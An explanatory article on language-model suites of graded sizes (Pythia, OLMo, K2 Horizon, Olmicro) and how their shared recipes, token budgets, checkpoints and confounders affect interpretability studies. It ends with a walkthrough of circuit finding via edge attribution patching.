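# Language model suites of graded sizes for interpretability research

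## What a graded model suite is and the comparisons it allows

A graded suite is a set of language models trained with the same recipe at different sizes. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Researchers use graded suites to study how the internal workings of these networks vary with size. Many suites also include copies saved during training, so researchers can also study when changes happen during training.

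The best-known suite is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) put consistency between the sizes ahead of performance, and accepted design choices that they expected to hurt the smaller models. Pythia is now old, and its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, according to *Introducing Olmicro*. *Introducing Olmicro* announces a newer suite of five models, which the research institute Ai2 released on November 30, 2026.

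A looser term, size ladder, means any sequence of models that researchers order by size to study the effect of size, whether or not anyone built the sequence for that purpose. The term includes every graded suite but also many sequences that don't qualify as one, which causes much of the trouble in this field.

### Inside a language model

A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers that training adjusts. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, so "70M" means 70 million parameters and "12B" means 12 billion. Some parameters only turn input text into vectors or vectors back into output text, and in a small model these can be the majority. Pythia 70M has only about 19 million other parameters. The largest Pythia model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by total count, and about 600 times the size without the input and output parameters. Biderman and colleagues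 recommend leaving these parameters out of the count for most analyses.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words produced by a program called a tokenizer. During training, the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Each Pythia model went through 143,000 of these adjustments, called steps, with about two million tokens in each, for a total of about 300 billion training tokens. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at one point during training.

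Almost all the models in question are transformers, an architecture that consists of a stack of layers. Pythia 70M has 6 layers and Pythia 12B has 36. At each token position the transformer carries a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. Researchers call the vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the stream after any layer is a plain sum:

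residual stream = vector for the token itself + everything the attention heads have added so far + everything the MLPs have added so far

The sum matters for interpretability, because a researcher can take out or change one component's contribution and measure what happens to the prediction.

Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. Pythia 70M, the smallest Pythia model, has 8 heads per layer and 48 in total, while Pythia 12B, the largest, has 40 per layer and 1,440 in total. An MLP works within a single position and transforms the information already there. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of how the two work together. Once a head has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge"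 into one position's stream, an MLP has to combine them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Features and circuits

Interpretability researchers call that representation of the bridge a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activations, often a direction, that goes along with a concept and has a causal effect on it. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. By this definition, the Golden Gate direction should be strong when the text concerns the bridge, and artificially strengthening it should push the output towards the bridge, while suppressing it should do the reverse. Researchers study directions as well as single neurons because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. A common tool for finding features is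 the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

A circuit is a small set of components, together with the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. The standard example is the induction circuit. Take the text "Marta Kowal rang the bell. Marta", and suppose that each name is one token. A model with an induction circuit gives "Kowal" a high probability as the next token, even if the name never occurred in training. It takes two heads:

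1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The stream at "Kowal" now contains the information that "Marta" preceded it.
2. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer attends to the position that carries this information and copies the token found there, "Kowal", into the current stream.

The second head depends on what the first has written. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which a first-layer head writes to the residual stream and a second-layer head reads the result. This dependence is also consistent with Elhage and colleagues' finding that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

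### Does the finding hold for a larger model?

Elhage and colleagues worked out this circuit in models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They left larger models to a later paper. GPT-3, the large model of the time, had 96 layers and included MLPs. Most detailed work since then has been similar but on a bigger scale, with researchers closely analysing one behaviour in one fairly small model at the end of its training. They limit their work this way mostly to save time and resources. Barez and colleagues point out that in large models the relevant computation may be spread over many components, which takes far more of both to untangle.

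The other reason is access. Most of the classical methods need a model's weights or activations, which companies do not release for their strongest systems. As *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes it, frontier laboratories therefore study their own models privately, while academic groups study small open ones and hope that the findings generalize. Few researchers directly measure whether they do. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what would justify generalizing a claim about the mechanism inside one model, and which other models the claim would cover.

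An experimental result can depend on both model size and training time. Biderman and colleagues tested whether the Pythia models multiply more accurately when the numbers are common in the training text. They compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth, giving the model four worked examples each time. The gap grew from 2.8 percentage points at step 13,000 to 8.6 at the end of training in the 160M model, and from 12.6 to 66.0 in the 2.8B model. Someone who had only the small model, or only an early checkpoint of the larger one, would have concluded that frequency has a fairly small effect. Part of the explanation is that models below a billion parameters can hardly do the task, so there is little accuracy for frequency to affect. Findings about circuits may also vary with size and training time.

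### Confounders

The obvious remedy is to look inside a larger model as well. Suppose a team finds a certain type of attention head in a 1B model, searches for it in a 7B model from another developer and does not find it. It is tempting to say that the head disappears with size. But suppose the 7B model also had different training data, a different tokenizer, and a final stage of distillation, in which developers train a model to match the output probabilities of another, usually larger, model. Each of these could explain the missing head:

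- The new data may contain less of the kind of text in which the head is useful.
- If the head's job was to join the pieces of a split word, a tokenizer that splits fewer words leaves it with little to do.
- Distillation changes the target of training, and the weights may have settled into another solution.

These are confounders, meaning factors other than size that also differ between the two models and could explain the observed result. Measuring the same two models more closely does not help much, because there are four possible causes and only one comparison. The team needs a 7B model trained with the 1B model's recipe, or a 1B model trained with the 7B model's recipe. A graded suite provides models of different sizes trained with the same recipe.

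Comparing models that differ in data and tokenizer as well as size can give decent evidence that a mechanism is widespread, but it gives poor evidence that size made the mechanism appear, vanish or change. If the team had found the head in both models, the differences in data and tokenizer would have strengthened the evidence that the head is widespread, because it would have appeared despite them.

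Even in a good suite, the models differ in more than their number of parameters. Pythia 410M has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, while Pythia 1.0B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048. If a circuit differs between those two, the cause could be depth or width. The learning rate also falls from the smallest models in the suite to the largest. Differences in training data can be ruled out, because the models were all trained on the same text.

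### Three requirements, and the families that missed them

Biderman and colleagues set three requirements for a suite that is fit for scientific work.

*Public access* means that the developers release the models and train them on data that others can obtain. *Training provenance* means that intermediate checkpoints are available, the training procedure is well documented, every model sees the same data in the same order, and researchers can identify the exact text a model had seen by each checkpoint. *Consistency across scale* means that the models share a design reasonably close to common practice for large models, and that their sizes span several orders of magnitude.

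They then compared the model families that researchers were using at the time and found none that met all three. The checkpoint column below shows the fewest checkpoints available for any model in the family. A "1" means only the finished model is available.

| Family | Models and range | Checkpoints | Where it fell short in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4, from 124M to 1.5B | 1 | Provenance: no view of training. Access: OpenAI did not release the training text. The range is only about twelvefold. |
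| GPT-3 | 4, by outside estimate from 350M to 175B | 1 | Access: a paid interface, with substantial limits on research. Provenance: no view of training. |
| GPT-Neo | 6, from 125M to 20B | 30 | Consistency and provenance: architecture details, training code, tokenizer, data and data order differ between models. |
| OPT | 9, from 125M to 175B | 2 | Access: the training data are not public. Provenance: few checkpoints. |
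| T5 | 5, from 60M to 11B | 1 | Provenance: no view of training. Outsiders later rebuilt and released the data. |
| BLOOM | 5, from 560M to 176B | 8 | Access: data on application only. Provenance: the order is mostly the same, with small undocumented differences. |
| Pythia | 8, from 70M to 12B | 154 | Meets all three. |

The developers of the only suite that passed also chose the criteria and judged the suites. Still, most of the faults they found are matters of fact. For instance, when training became unstable, BLOOM's developers rewound it and skipped the text that had caused the problem, so the BLOOM models did not all see quite the same data.

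The GPT-Neo models were trained on slightly different datasets in different orders, so they are not a consistent suite, although they share a developer and increase steadily in size. Biderman and colleagues note that people commonly used them as if they were consistent. An earlier group that studied how memorization grows with model size remarked repeatedly on the lack of suitable suites but used GPT-Neo anyway. Their comparison had a milder form of the problem in the invented example of the 1B and 7B models.

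### What each kind of evidence can answer

The most direct use of a graded suite is to follow one circuit across model sizes and training checkpoints to see whether it exists at each size and when it forms. The heads of a 48-head model do not match one-to-one with those of a 1,440-head model, so researchers have to recognise the circuit by its function rather than its position. Researchers can also compare whole sets of internal representations to see whether small and large models learn the same things in general.

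Both kinds of comparison usually rest on one training run per size, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance. Repeated runs show how large these chance differences are, and so how large a difference between sizes must be to be taken seriously. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 repetitions of their suite would cost about 10 million dollars, and trained only one copy of each model. Repeating a run with one thing altered shows the effect of that change. The same team retrained several models on the last 7% of their data with masculine pronouns swapped for feminine ones. Measured gender bias fell, and because nothing else had changed, they could attribute the fall to the swap.

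Feature dictionaries can show which concepts a model of a given size represents, but they add a confounder because researchers also have to train each dictionary and choose its settings. Commercial families contain much stronger models than the academic suites do. However, their training recipes often vary from size to size, so they are better for showing that something is widespread than for isolating the effect of size. Families inside AI companies come closest to frontier systems, but outsiders can rarely check the results. Tiny models trained on synthetic text are the furthest from frontier systems. The experimenter knows everything about their data, but it is unclear whether real language works the same way.

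Prediction is the most direct test of whether findings from small models transfer to larger ones. Researchers fit a trend to the small models, use it to forecast the large model's results, and measure the error. Ai2 did this with the four smaller Olmicro models and came within 0.3 points of the largest model's average benchmark score. Forecasting which circuits a model contains is harder than forecasting what it can do.

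## How the open suites are built and what each holds constant

EleutherAI built Pythia mainly for comparisons between sizes. Later developers also wanted models that people would use, so they accepted more variation between sizes.

### Pythia

EleutherAI trained each of Pythia's eight sizes twice, for a total of 16 models. It trained one set on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on the same collection after removing near-duplicate documents.

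At every step, each model processed a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Within each copy, the data order (the sequence in which training presents the text) is the same for all eight sizes, so at step 50,000 the 70M and 12B models have processed the same text.

Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the untrained network, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step. They also released a tool that reconstructs any training batch. A researcher who finds that a circuit forms between steps 4,000 and 5,000 can look up the 2.1 billion tokens the model was trained on in that interval.

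Because Pythia's data order is public, other teams can add models to the suite later. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four new 31M models on Pythia's first 10 billion tokens, in the same order and from one shared set of starting weights. Three of the models differ only in how fast the output matrix learns, so the team could trace differences in the timing of the models' development to that setting, although they trained each model only once.

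The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens under Pythia's tokenizer, so training never reached about a tenth of it, and word counts over the whole Pile overstate how often words appeared in training. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens. Models trained on it started a second pass at about step 98,700 and went through nearly half of the text twice. Comparing the two sets of models therefore means comparing the effects of duplicate text in the standard Pile with those of a partial second pass over the deduplicated Pile.

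### What still varies between the Pythia sizes

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width of residual stream | Heads per layer | Width of each head | Peak learning rate | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 0.00100 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 85M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 0.00060 | 1,900 |
| 410M | 302M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 0.00030 | 730 |
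| 1.0B | 806M | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 0.00030 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 1.21B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 0.00020 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 2.52B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 0.00016 | 110 |
| 6.9B | 6.44B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 0.00012 | 43 |
| 12B | 11.3B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 0.00012 | 25 |

Embeddings, the parameters that convert between text and vectors, make up about 73% of the 70M model and about 6% of the 12B model. Plotting an internal property against the sizes in the models' names will therefore compress the small end of the scale.

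The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. It falls about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest, as is normal, because large models usually need smaller steps. One fixed value would have suited some sizes much better than others. Using "the same recipe" at every size means that the developers chose such settings in the same way, though the values can differ.

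Head width differs between Pythia models and gets too little attention. Pythia 410M has 16 heads per layer with 64 dimensions each, while Pythia 1.0B has 8 heads per layer with 256 dimensions each. A wider head can carry more information between positions, so one head in the 1.0B model may do what takes several heads in the 410M model. A team that finds fewer heads involved in the larger model should first check whether head width explains the difference.

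EleutherAI kept some settings constant across sizes that other developers would have adjusted. All the models use the same batch size, which is four to eight times what was standard for models below a billion parameters. They also all run the attention heads and the MLP of each layer in parallel, a design that developers generally avoided below 6 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues nevertheless found that the small models performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

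Because of Pythia's parallel design, a circuit may span more layers than it would in a model of another design. In most transformers, an MLP can use what the attention heads in its own layer have just written to the residual stream. In Pythia it can't, because the heads and the MLP read from the stream at the same point. If a head in layer 5 brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together, the MLP that combines them has to be in layer 6 or later.

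### The first release and its repair

The current Pythia suite is the second version. In the first, the learning rate of every model up to 2.8B fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, while that of the 6.9B and 12B models fell to zero. Any difference this caused between the 2.8B and 6.9B models would have looked like an effect of size. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models also used batches twice as large as the rest, and there were no checkpoints between the start of training and step 1,000.

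EleutherAI fixed all of this and retrained both copies. Biderman and colleagues then repeated their experiments and confirmed that the changes had not significantly affected the findings. Training the eight sizes once takes 136,070 GPU hours, more than half of them for the 12B model. Training both copies and then retraining them took 544,280 GPU hours in total. This amount of computation helps explain why EleutherAI trained one model per size and left repeated runs to a later project, PolyPythias.

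EleutherAI replaced the old models with the new ones on March 31, 2023, and the old ones remain available separately. It had also renamed the models that January, when it began to include embeddings in the parameter counts. The 70M model was previously called "19M", and the 12B model "13B". Results from early 2023 may therefore come from different weights than the current ones, or be listed under a different name for the same model size.

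### The OLMo generations

Ai2 publishes its data, code and checkpoints about as openly as EleutherAI does. It released the first OLMo models in 2024, and the second generation, OLMo 2, has four sizes: 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B. The four models share a similar recipe, but the number of training tokens is not the same for all of them. The 1B model was trained on 4 trillion tokens, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2 Unveils the Tiniest OLMo 2 Model* (2025). Ai2's *OLMo 2* page gives up to 5 trillion for the 7B and 13B models and up to 6 trillion for the 32B. Work that uses the models can leave out these differences. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for instance, gives a single figure of 5.9 trillion for both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

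Ai2 trained the OLMo 2 1B model on two data mixtures, OLMo-mix-1124 and Dolmino-mix-1124, and trained the larger models in a similar way. A data mixture fixes the proportions of web pages, code, papers and other sources, but not the order of the documents. Two models with the same mixture can therefore differ in data order, and Ai2 deliberately varied the order in OLMo 2's second training stage. For the 13B model, it ran that stage several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, and then averaged the resulting weights. Because no single run produced the finished model, someone who follows a circuit through the checkpoints will find a jump at the end that comes from the averaging and not from further training.

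The checkpoints are easy to use. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* model card, each name gives the stage, the step and the number of tokens so far, and the runs that went into the average have their own labels. Ai2 also published a separate set of checkpoints from the beginning of the 1B model's training, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*.

Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on November 20, 2025. In a description quoted in Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, Ai2 describes the release as having two sizes, 7B and 32B, and including every stage, checkpoint and data point. Two sizes can reveal a difference, but they can't show whether it is part of a trend. For studying how a model of one size changes during training, Olmo 3 offers far more capable models than any in Pythia.

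OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 also differ from Pythia in that they rescale each component's output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas Pythia rescales each component's input. They also rescale inside the attention heads to keep attention scores from growing too large. Measurements of how much each layer adds to the residual stream are therefore not directly comparable between the two designs.

### LLM360 and K2 Horizon

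LLM360 is both a family of models and a standard of openness under which developers release a model's training data, logs, code and checkpoints from every stage. Its earlier K2 models appeared one at a time, so they were useful for studying training but not the effects of size. One had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the current family's immediate predecessor, which was also a single base model.

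The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) launched K2 Horizon in six sizes on September 3, 2026. MBZUAI (2026), the Abu Dhabi university that houses the institute, announced that all six share a core architecture and training methodology, though the 0.9B model has a smaller vocabulary. The K2 Team's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), makes the narrower claim that four of the models share one corpus and recipe. These four fall into two pairs with different data orders, labelled A and B here.

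| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width | Pretraining tokens | Data order | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.88B | 28 | 1,536 | 5.0T | Separate | 36 |
| 3.7B | 3.8B | 36 | 2,560 | 21.9T | A | 68 |
| 7B | 6.9B | 36 | 4,096 | 21.9T | B | 70 |
| 32B | 32.2B | 64 | 5,120 | 21.9T | B | 69 |
| 36B-A4B | 36.2B (4.7B active) | 48 | 2,560 | 21.9T | A | 69 |
| 375B-A23B | 376B (23.6B active) | 61 | 6,144 | 15.1T | Separate | 68 |

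The 36B-A4B and 375B-A23B models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain many MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so each prediction uses only the "active" parameters. The other four models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every prediction.

The 7B and 32B are the best pair for interpretability research. Both are dense and received identical batches at every step, and the 32B is 4.6 times the size of the 7B. Their training data match as closely as those of two Pythia models, and both are far more capable than the Pythia models. The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models also received identical batches, which makes them useful for comparing a dense model with a sparse one of the same width. However, the sparse model also has 12 more layers and is the only one in the family that uses experts inside its attention heads.

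The 3.7B and 7B K2 Horizon models have the same number of layers, number of heads and head width, so they differ mainly in the width of the residual stream and the MLPs. This makes them a cleaner test of width than the nearest Pythia pair, the 2.8B and 6.9B models, which also differ in head width. However, the data order differs between the two K2 Horizon models.

IFM offers some evidence that the four models trained in comparable ways. The team divided each model's loss throughout training, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by its final loss, and the four resulting curves almost matched. The division forces the curves to meet only at the end of training, so it doesn't explain why they agree earlier. But loss measures only the overall quality of prediction, and models with the same loss curve could still differ internally.

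IFM rewound the 7B run 43 times and the 32B run 13 times. The 7B rewinds, one of which went back 22,124 steps, were mostly because of sudden jumps in the loss. Unlike the rewinding of BLOOM, this left the two data orders matched. But with one run per size, nobody can tell whether a peculiarity of the 7B model comes from its size or from its unusually rough training.

The smallest and largest models don't belong in the controlled comparison. The 0.9B model has a different vocabulary and learning-rate schedule than the others and was trained on less than a quarter as many tokens. IFM changed the 375B model's data mixture partway through training and reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The recipes differ most between sizes in the final training for chat and agent tasks, so researchers studying size should use the checkpoints from the end of pretraining rather than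 the finished assistants.

The pretraining data for all the K2 Horizon models also includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. They include worked mathematical solutions written by Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, so some of what researchers find inside K2 Horizon may reflect patterns in those two models' output. This is less of a concern with Pythia, whose training text is older and mostly written by people.

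IFM released the family in pieces. At launch, MBZUAI described every model as fully open, with weights, code and training data. But IFM's model card for *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* listed the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code as coming later, and its *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* card described a preliminary model, with the final one still to come. Only the 7B model's checkpoints were listed as already released, on IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* card. By November the technical report linked to 380 public checkpoints across all six models and every stage of training.

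K2 Horizon has many checkpoints, but its training runs are so long that the checkpoints are far apart. Even if all 70 checkpoints of the 7B model came from pretraining, the average gap between them would be about 313 billion tokens, which is longer than an entire Pythia run. The suite is therefore useful for studying changes over the middle and end of training, but poorly suited to finding when a circuit forms near the start.

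The sizes in model names can also mislead, because IFM leaves out embedding parameters and EleutherAI includes them. Most K2 Horizon models have a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so the "7B" model would be a 9B model under Pythia's convention.

### Olmicro

Olmicro is the closest of the new suites to Pythia in purpose. Ai2 trained all five sizes (275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B and 2.7B) in three stages: pretraining on 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens depending on size, mid-training on 100 billion carefully selected tokens, and training on another 100 billion tokens to extend the context length to about 64,000 tokens.

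The 1,707 checkpoints are available now. There is one for every thousand steps, except in the last stage, where all models but the largest have one for every five thousand. *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, adds that Ai2 included the optimizer's saved state, so outsiders can properly resume a run partway through. Ai2 did not release the versions it had trained further for mathematical reasoning. Other groups could also train a similar suite, since pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight current GPUs, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines.

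Ai2 presents the five Olmicro models as sharing a recipe, which doesn't guarantee that they share a data order. Because the runs differ greatly in length, two sizes could share an order at most until the shorter run ends. Anyone who wants to compare the models batch by batch, as Pythia allows, would need to check the released data and code first.

The biggest change is that only 20% of the layers in each Olmicro model use ordinary attention. The other 80% are Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent. They keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far and update it with each new token, whereas an attention head looks back at all earlier positions. This saves much memory on long texts, but it also means that the recurrent layers have no attention patterns to examine, and researchers commonly identify induction heads by their attention patterns. A circuit that seems to be missing from Olmicro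 may be in a recurrent layer, where the standard tools can't detect it.

In March, Ai2 (2026) also released Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model with the same kind of mixed architecture, together with a controlled comparison against the conventional Olmo 3 7B. If a mechanism differs between Pythia and Olmicro, researchers can look for the same difference between these two models, which are the same size.

Neither new suite spans the several orders of magnitude in size that Biderman and colleagues asked for. Olmicro covers a factor of about 10, and the three dense K2 Horizon models that share a recipe cover a factor of 8.5. Pythia is the least capable of these suites but still has by far the widest controlled range of sizes.

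### Equal or proportional token budgets

Anyone who designs a suite has to decide how much text each size gets. One equation limits the choice:

tokens per parameter = training tokens ÷ parameters

As models grow, a designer can hold constant either the number of training tokens or the ratio of tokens to parameters, but not both. The table shows the result for each suite, counting all parameters and, for K2 Horizon and Olmicro, only pretraining tokens.

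| Suite | Smallest model | Largest model | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 0.30T tokens | 12B, 0.30T tokens | 4,300 down to 25 |
| K2 Horizon (dense, common recipe) | 3.7B, 21.9T tokens | 32B, 21.9T tokens | 4,300 down to 630 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 4T tokens | 32B, up to 6T tokens | about 4,000 down to 190 |
| Olmicro | 275M, 0.42T tokens | 2.7B, 5.07T tokens | 1,500 up to 1,900 |

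Pythia's equal token budgets make it well suited to questions about exposure. Suppose a fact appears once in every 100 billion training tokens. Every Pythia model is trained on it three times, so if only the larger ones can recall it, greater exposure can't be the reason. Biderman and colleagues' multiplication experiment relied on all sizes having been trained on each number equally often by any given step. In Olmicro, the smallest model would be trained on the same fact about 4 times and the largest about 51 times. If only the largest recalls it, the cause could be its size or the 47 extra exposures.

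Equal token budgets leave the models at very different stages of development. The 70M model has had 4,300 tokens for each parameter and has probably improved about as much as it can. The 12B model has had only 25 and would probably have kept improving for a long time. Suppose a team finds a compact, tidy circuit in Pythia 410M and a messy one in Pythia 12B. Large models may spread their work over more components, or circuits may become tidier with long training and the 12B model stopped too early. The team can't tell which explanation is right from Pythia's final models. Olmicro keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant, so undertraining of the larger model is a much less plausible explanation there.

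Olmicro's training budgets are less even across sizes than they look, because every model gets the same 200 billion tokens in the two later stages. Those tokens make up 32% of all training for the 275M model and under 4% for the 2.7B model, so specially selected text is a much larger share of the small model's training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing checkpoints from the end of pretraining.

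A shared data mixture also suits some sizes better than others. While planning K2 Horizon, IFM tried candidate mixtures on small models and used the trends to predict benchmark scores at 32B. The mixture that did best in 1.5B models was predicted to be the worst of three at 32B, though the gap was only about two points. Mathematical and instruction-style text helps small models quickly and then stops helping, whereas web text helps more as models grow. Ai2's separate DataDecide project varies the data instead.

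### Why an early checkpoint is not a finished short run

Checkpoints might allow models of different sizes to be compared at the same number of training tokens per parameter. Pythia 12B finishes at 25 tokens per parameter, a ratio Pythia 1.4B passed at about step 17,000, so the finished 12B model could be compared with the 1.4B checkpoint from that step.

The proposed comparison replaces one confounder with another, the learning rate. In Pythia the learning rate rises briefly at the start and then falls along a cosine curve, reaching a tenth of its peak at step 143,000. At step 17,000 the 1.4B model is still at about 97% of its peak rate. Large updates keep the parameters moving, and the small updates at the end of a run let them settle. If EleutherAI had planned a run of 17,000 steps, the rate would have fallen to a tenth of its peak by then. The proposal therefore compares a settled 12B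 model with an unsettled 1.4B model.

K2 Horizon's 375B model gives an idea of how much lowering the learning rate can affect the loss. With the rate constant at its peak, the loss fell only from 1.01 to 0.98 over the last 6.4 trillion tokens of pretraining. In the first stage of mid-training, IFM lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak, and the loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65 within 1.1 trillion tokens. Some of that drop must come from the model adapting to new text, but the contrast is still large.

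All the K2 Horizon models except the 0.9B kept their learning rate at its peak until pretraining ended. This makes their checkpoints easier to compare with one another than those of Pythia, whose learning rate fell during training. IFM then averaged the last few checkpoints, which has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate. In principle, a researcher could average checkpoints from halfway through a run to imitate a shorter one, but IFM averaged checkpoints 1,500 to 5,000 steps apart, and the public ones are much further apart on average.

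Weight decay also depends on the planned length of the run. It is a constant pull of the parameters towards zero, which gradually erases the influence of early training. IFM measures how long that influence lasts, as a fraction of the whole run:

timescale = 1 ÷ (learning rate × weight decay × number of steps)

For the 7B model, the weight decay timescale is 1 ÷ (0.0003 × 0.06 × 1,100,000), or about 5% of the run. Stopping the same run after 110,000 steps makes the timescale about 50% of the shortened run and leaves much more of the early training in the weights. A team planning a short run would have chosen stronger weight decay.

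The same caution applies to comparisons between suites. The OLMo 2 1B checkpoint at step 140,000 has been trained on 294 billion tokens, which is only 7% of that model's full training run but nearly all of Pythia 1.0B's.

The sound solution is to train the short run, or at least its ending. Olmicro makes this practical. A researcher could take the 2.7B model at 423 billion tokens, load the saved optimizer state, lower the learning rate and run the later stages. This would produce a 2.7B model trained on roughly as many tokens as the finished 275M model, giving an equal-token pair from a proportional suite.

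A single checkpoint can also be unrepresentative for no obvious reason. Early in mid-training, one checkpoint of K2 Horizon's 3.7B model scored about 28 points lower than before on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and about 15 points lower on school mathematics. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint that IFM tested. If a circuit disappears at one checkpoint and returns at the next, that may be a similar anomaly.

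At very early checkpoints, a model can also contain information that its output matrix has not yet learned to use. He et al. gave Pythia 1B the words "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000, the model gave the incorrect continuation "is" a higher probability than "are". When they passed the same internal state through the finished model's output matrix, "are" became more probable. Someone who dates a mechanism by the first correct answers will therefore date it too late. He et al. place the main reorganization of the output matrix between steps 512 and 1,600, a range in which Pythia has public checkpoints only at steps 512 and 1,000.

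### The suites side by side

| Suite | Sizes | Training tokens | Data order across sizes | Checkpoints | Architecture | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 8, from 70M to 12B, in two copies | 0.30T each | Identical within each copy | 154 per model | Transformer with attention and MLP in parallel | Apache 2.0 |
| OLMo 2 (2024–2025) | 4, from 1B to 32B | 4T to 6T | Similar mixture; order varies in the second stage | Throughout training | Transformer that rescales each component's output | Apache 2.0 |
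| Olmo 3 (2025) | 2, 7B and 32B | About 5.9T | Shared dataset | Every stage | As OLMo 2 | Apache 2.0 |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | 6, from 0.9B to 375B | 5T to 22T in pretraining | Identical within two pairs | 380 in total | Four dense transformers, two mixtures of experts | Apache 2.0; one dataset under CC BY 4.0 |
| Olmicro (2026) | 5, from 275M to 2.7B | 0.62T to 5.27T | Shared recipe; runs differ in length | 1,707 in total | 80% recurrent layers, 20% attention | Apache 2.0 |

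## Following one circuit across sizes and checkpoints

The main studies that follow a circuit across both sizes and checkpoints use Pythia, because its models of different sizes were trained on data in the same order and each has 154 checkpoints. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues began this line of work with *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They traced circuits for four simple tasks and concluded that analyzing a small, fully trained model can also be informative about larger models and longer training. Later studies mostly agree with them about which kinds of attention head the circuits rely on, but cast doubt on comparing circuits part by part.

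### How to find a circuit

The usual worked example is the indirect-object task. Its prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", since John, whose name appears twice, is the one giving the drink. For every possible next token the model computes a raw score, or logit, which it then converts into a probability. Researchers measure performance on the task as

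logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

A positive value means that the correct name has the higher score.

To find the components responsible, researchers need a second, corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one only in the detail that decides the answer. In the corrupted prompt, Mary rather than John gives the drink, so the correct continuation becomes "John". Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run therefore changes the information about who gives the drink and leaves most other things unchanged.

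Researchers then treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. The most direct way to test an edge is to send the corrupted activation along it and see how far the logit difference falls. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 80,581 edges in Pythia 410M, so testing each edge once at all 154 checkpoints would take more than 12 million model runs for a single task.

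Tigges and colleagues used a faster approximation, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and record what every component writes.
2. Work out how strongly the task score responds to a small change in each component's input. This is the gradient. A gradient at a single point can be misleading, because the response may be flat there and steep nearby, so EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.
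3. Score every edge with the formula below.
4. Rank the edges by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and look for the smallest set of top edges that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance.

edge score = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · average gradient at the receiver's input

The number of runs this takes does not depend on the number of edges. The last step uses a binary search over sizes from one edge to 5% of all edges.

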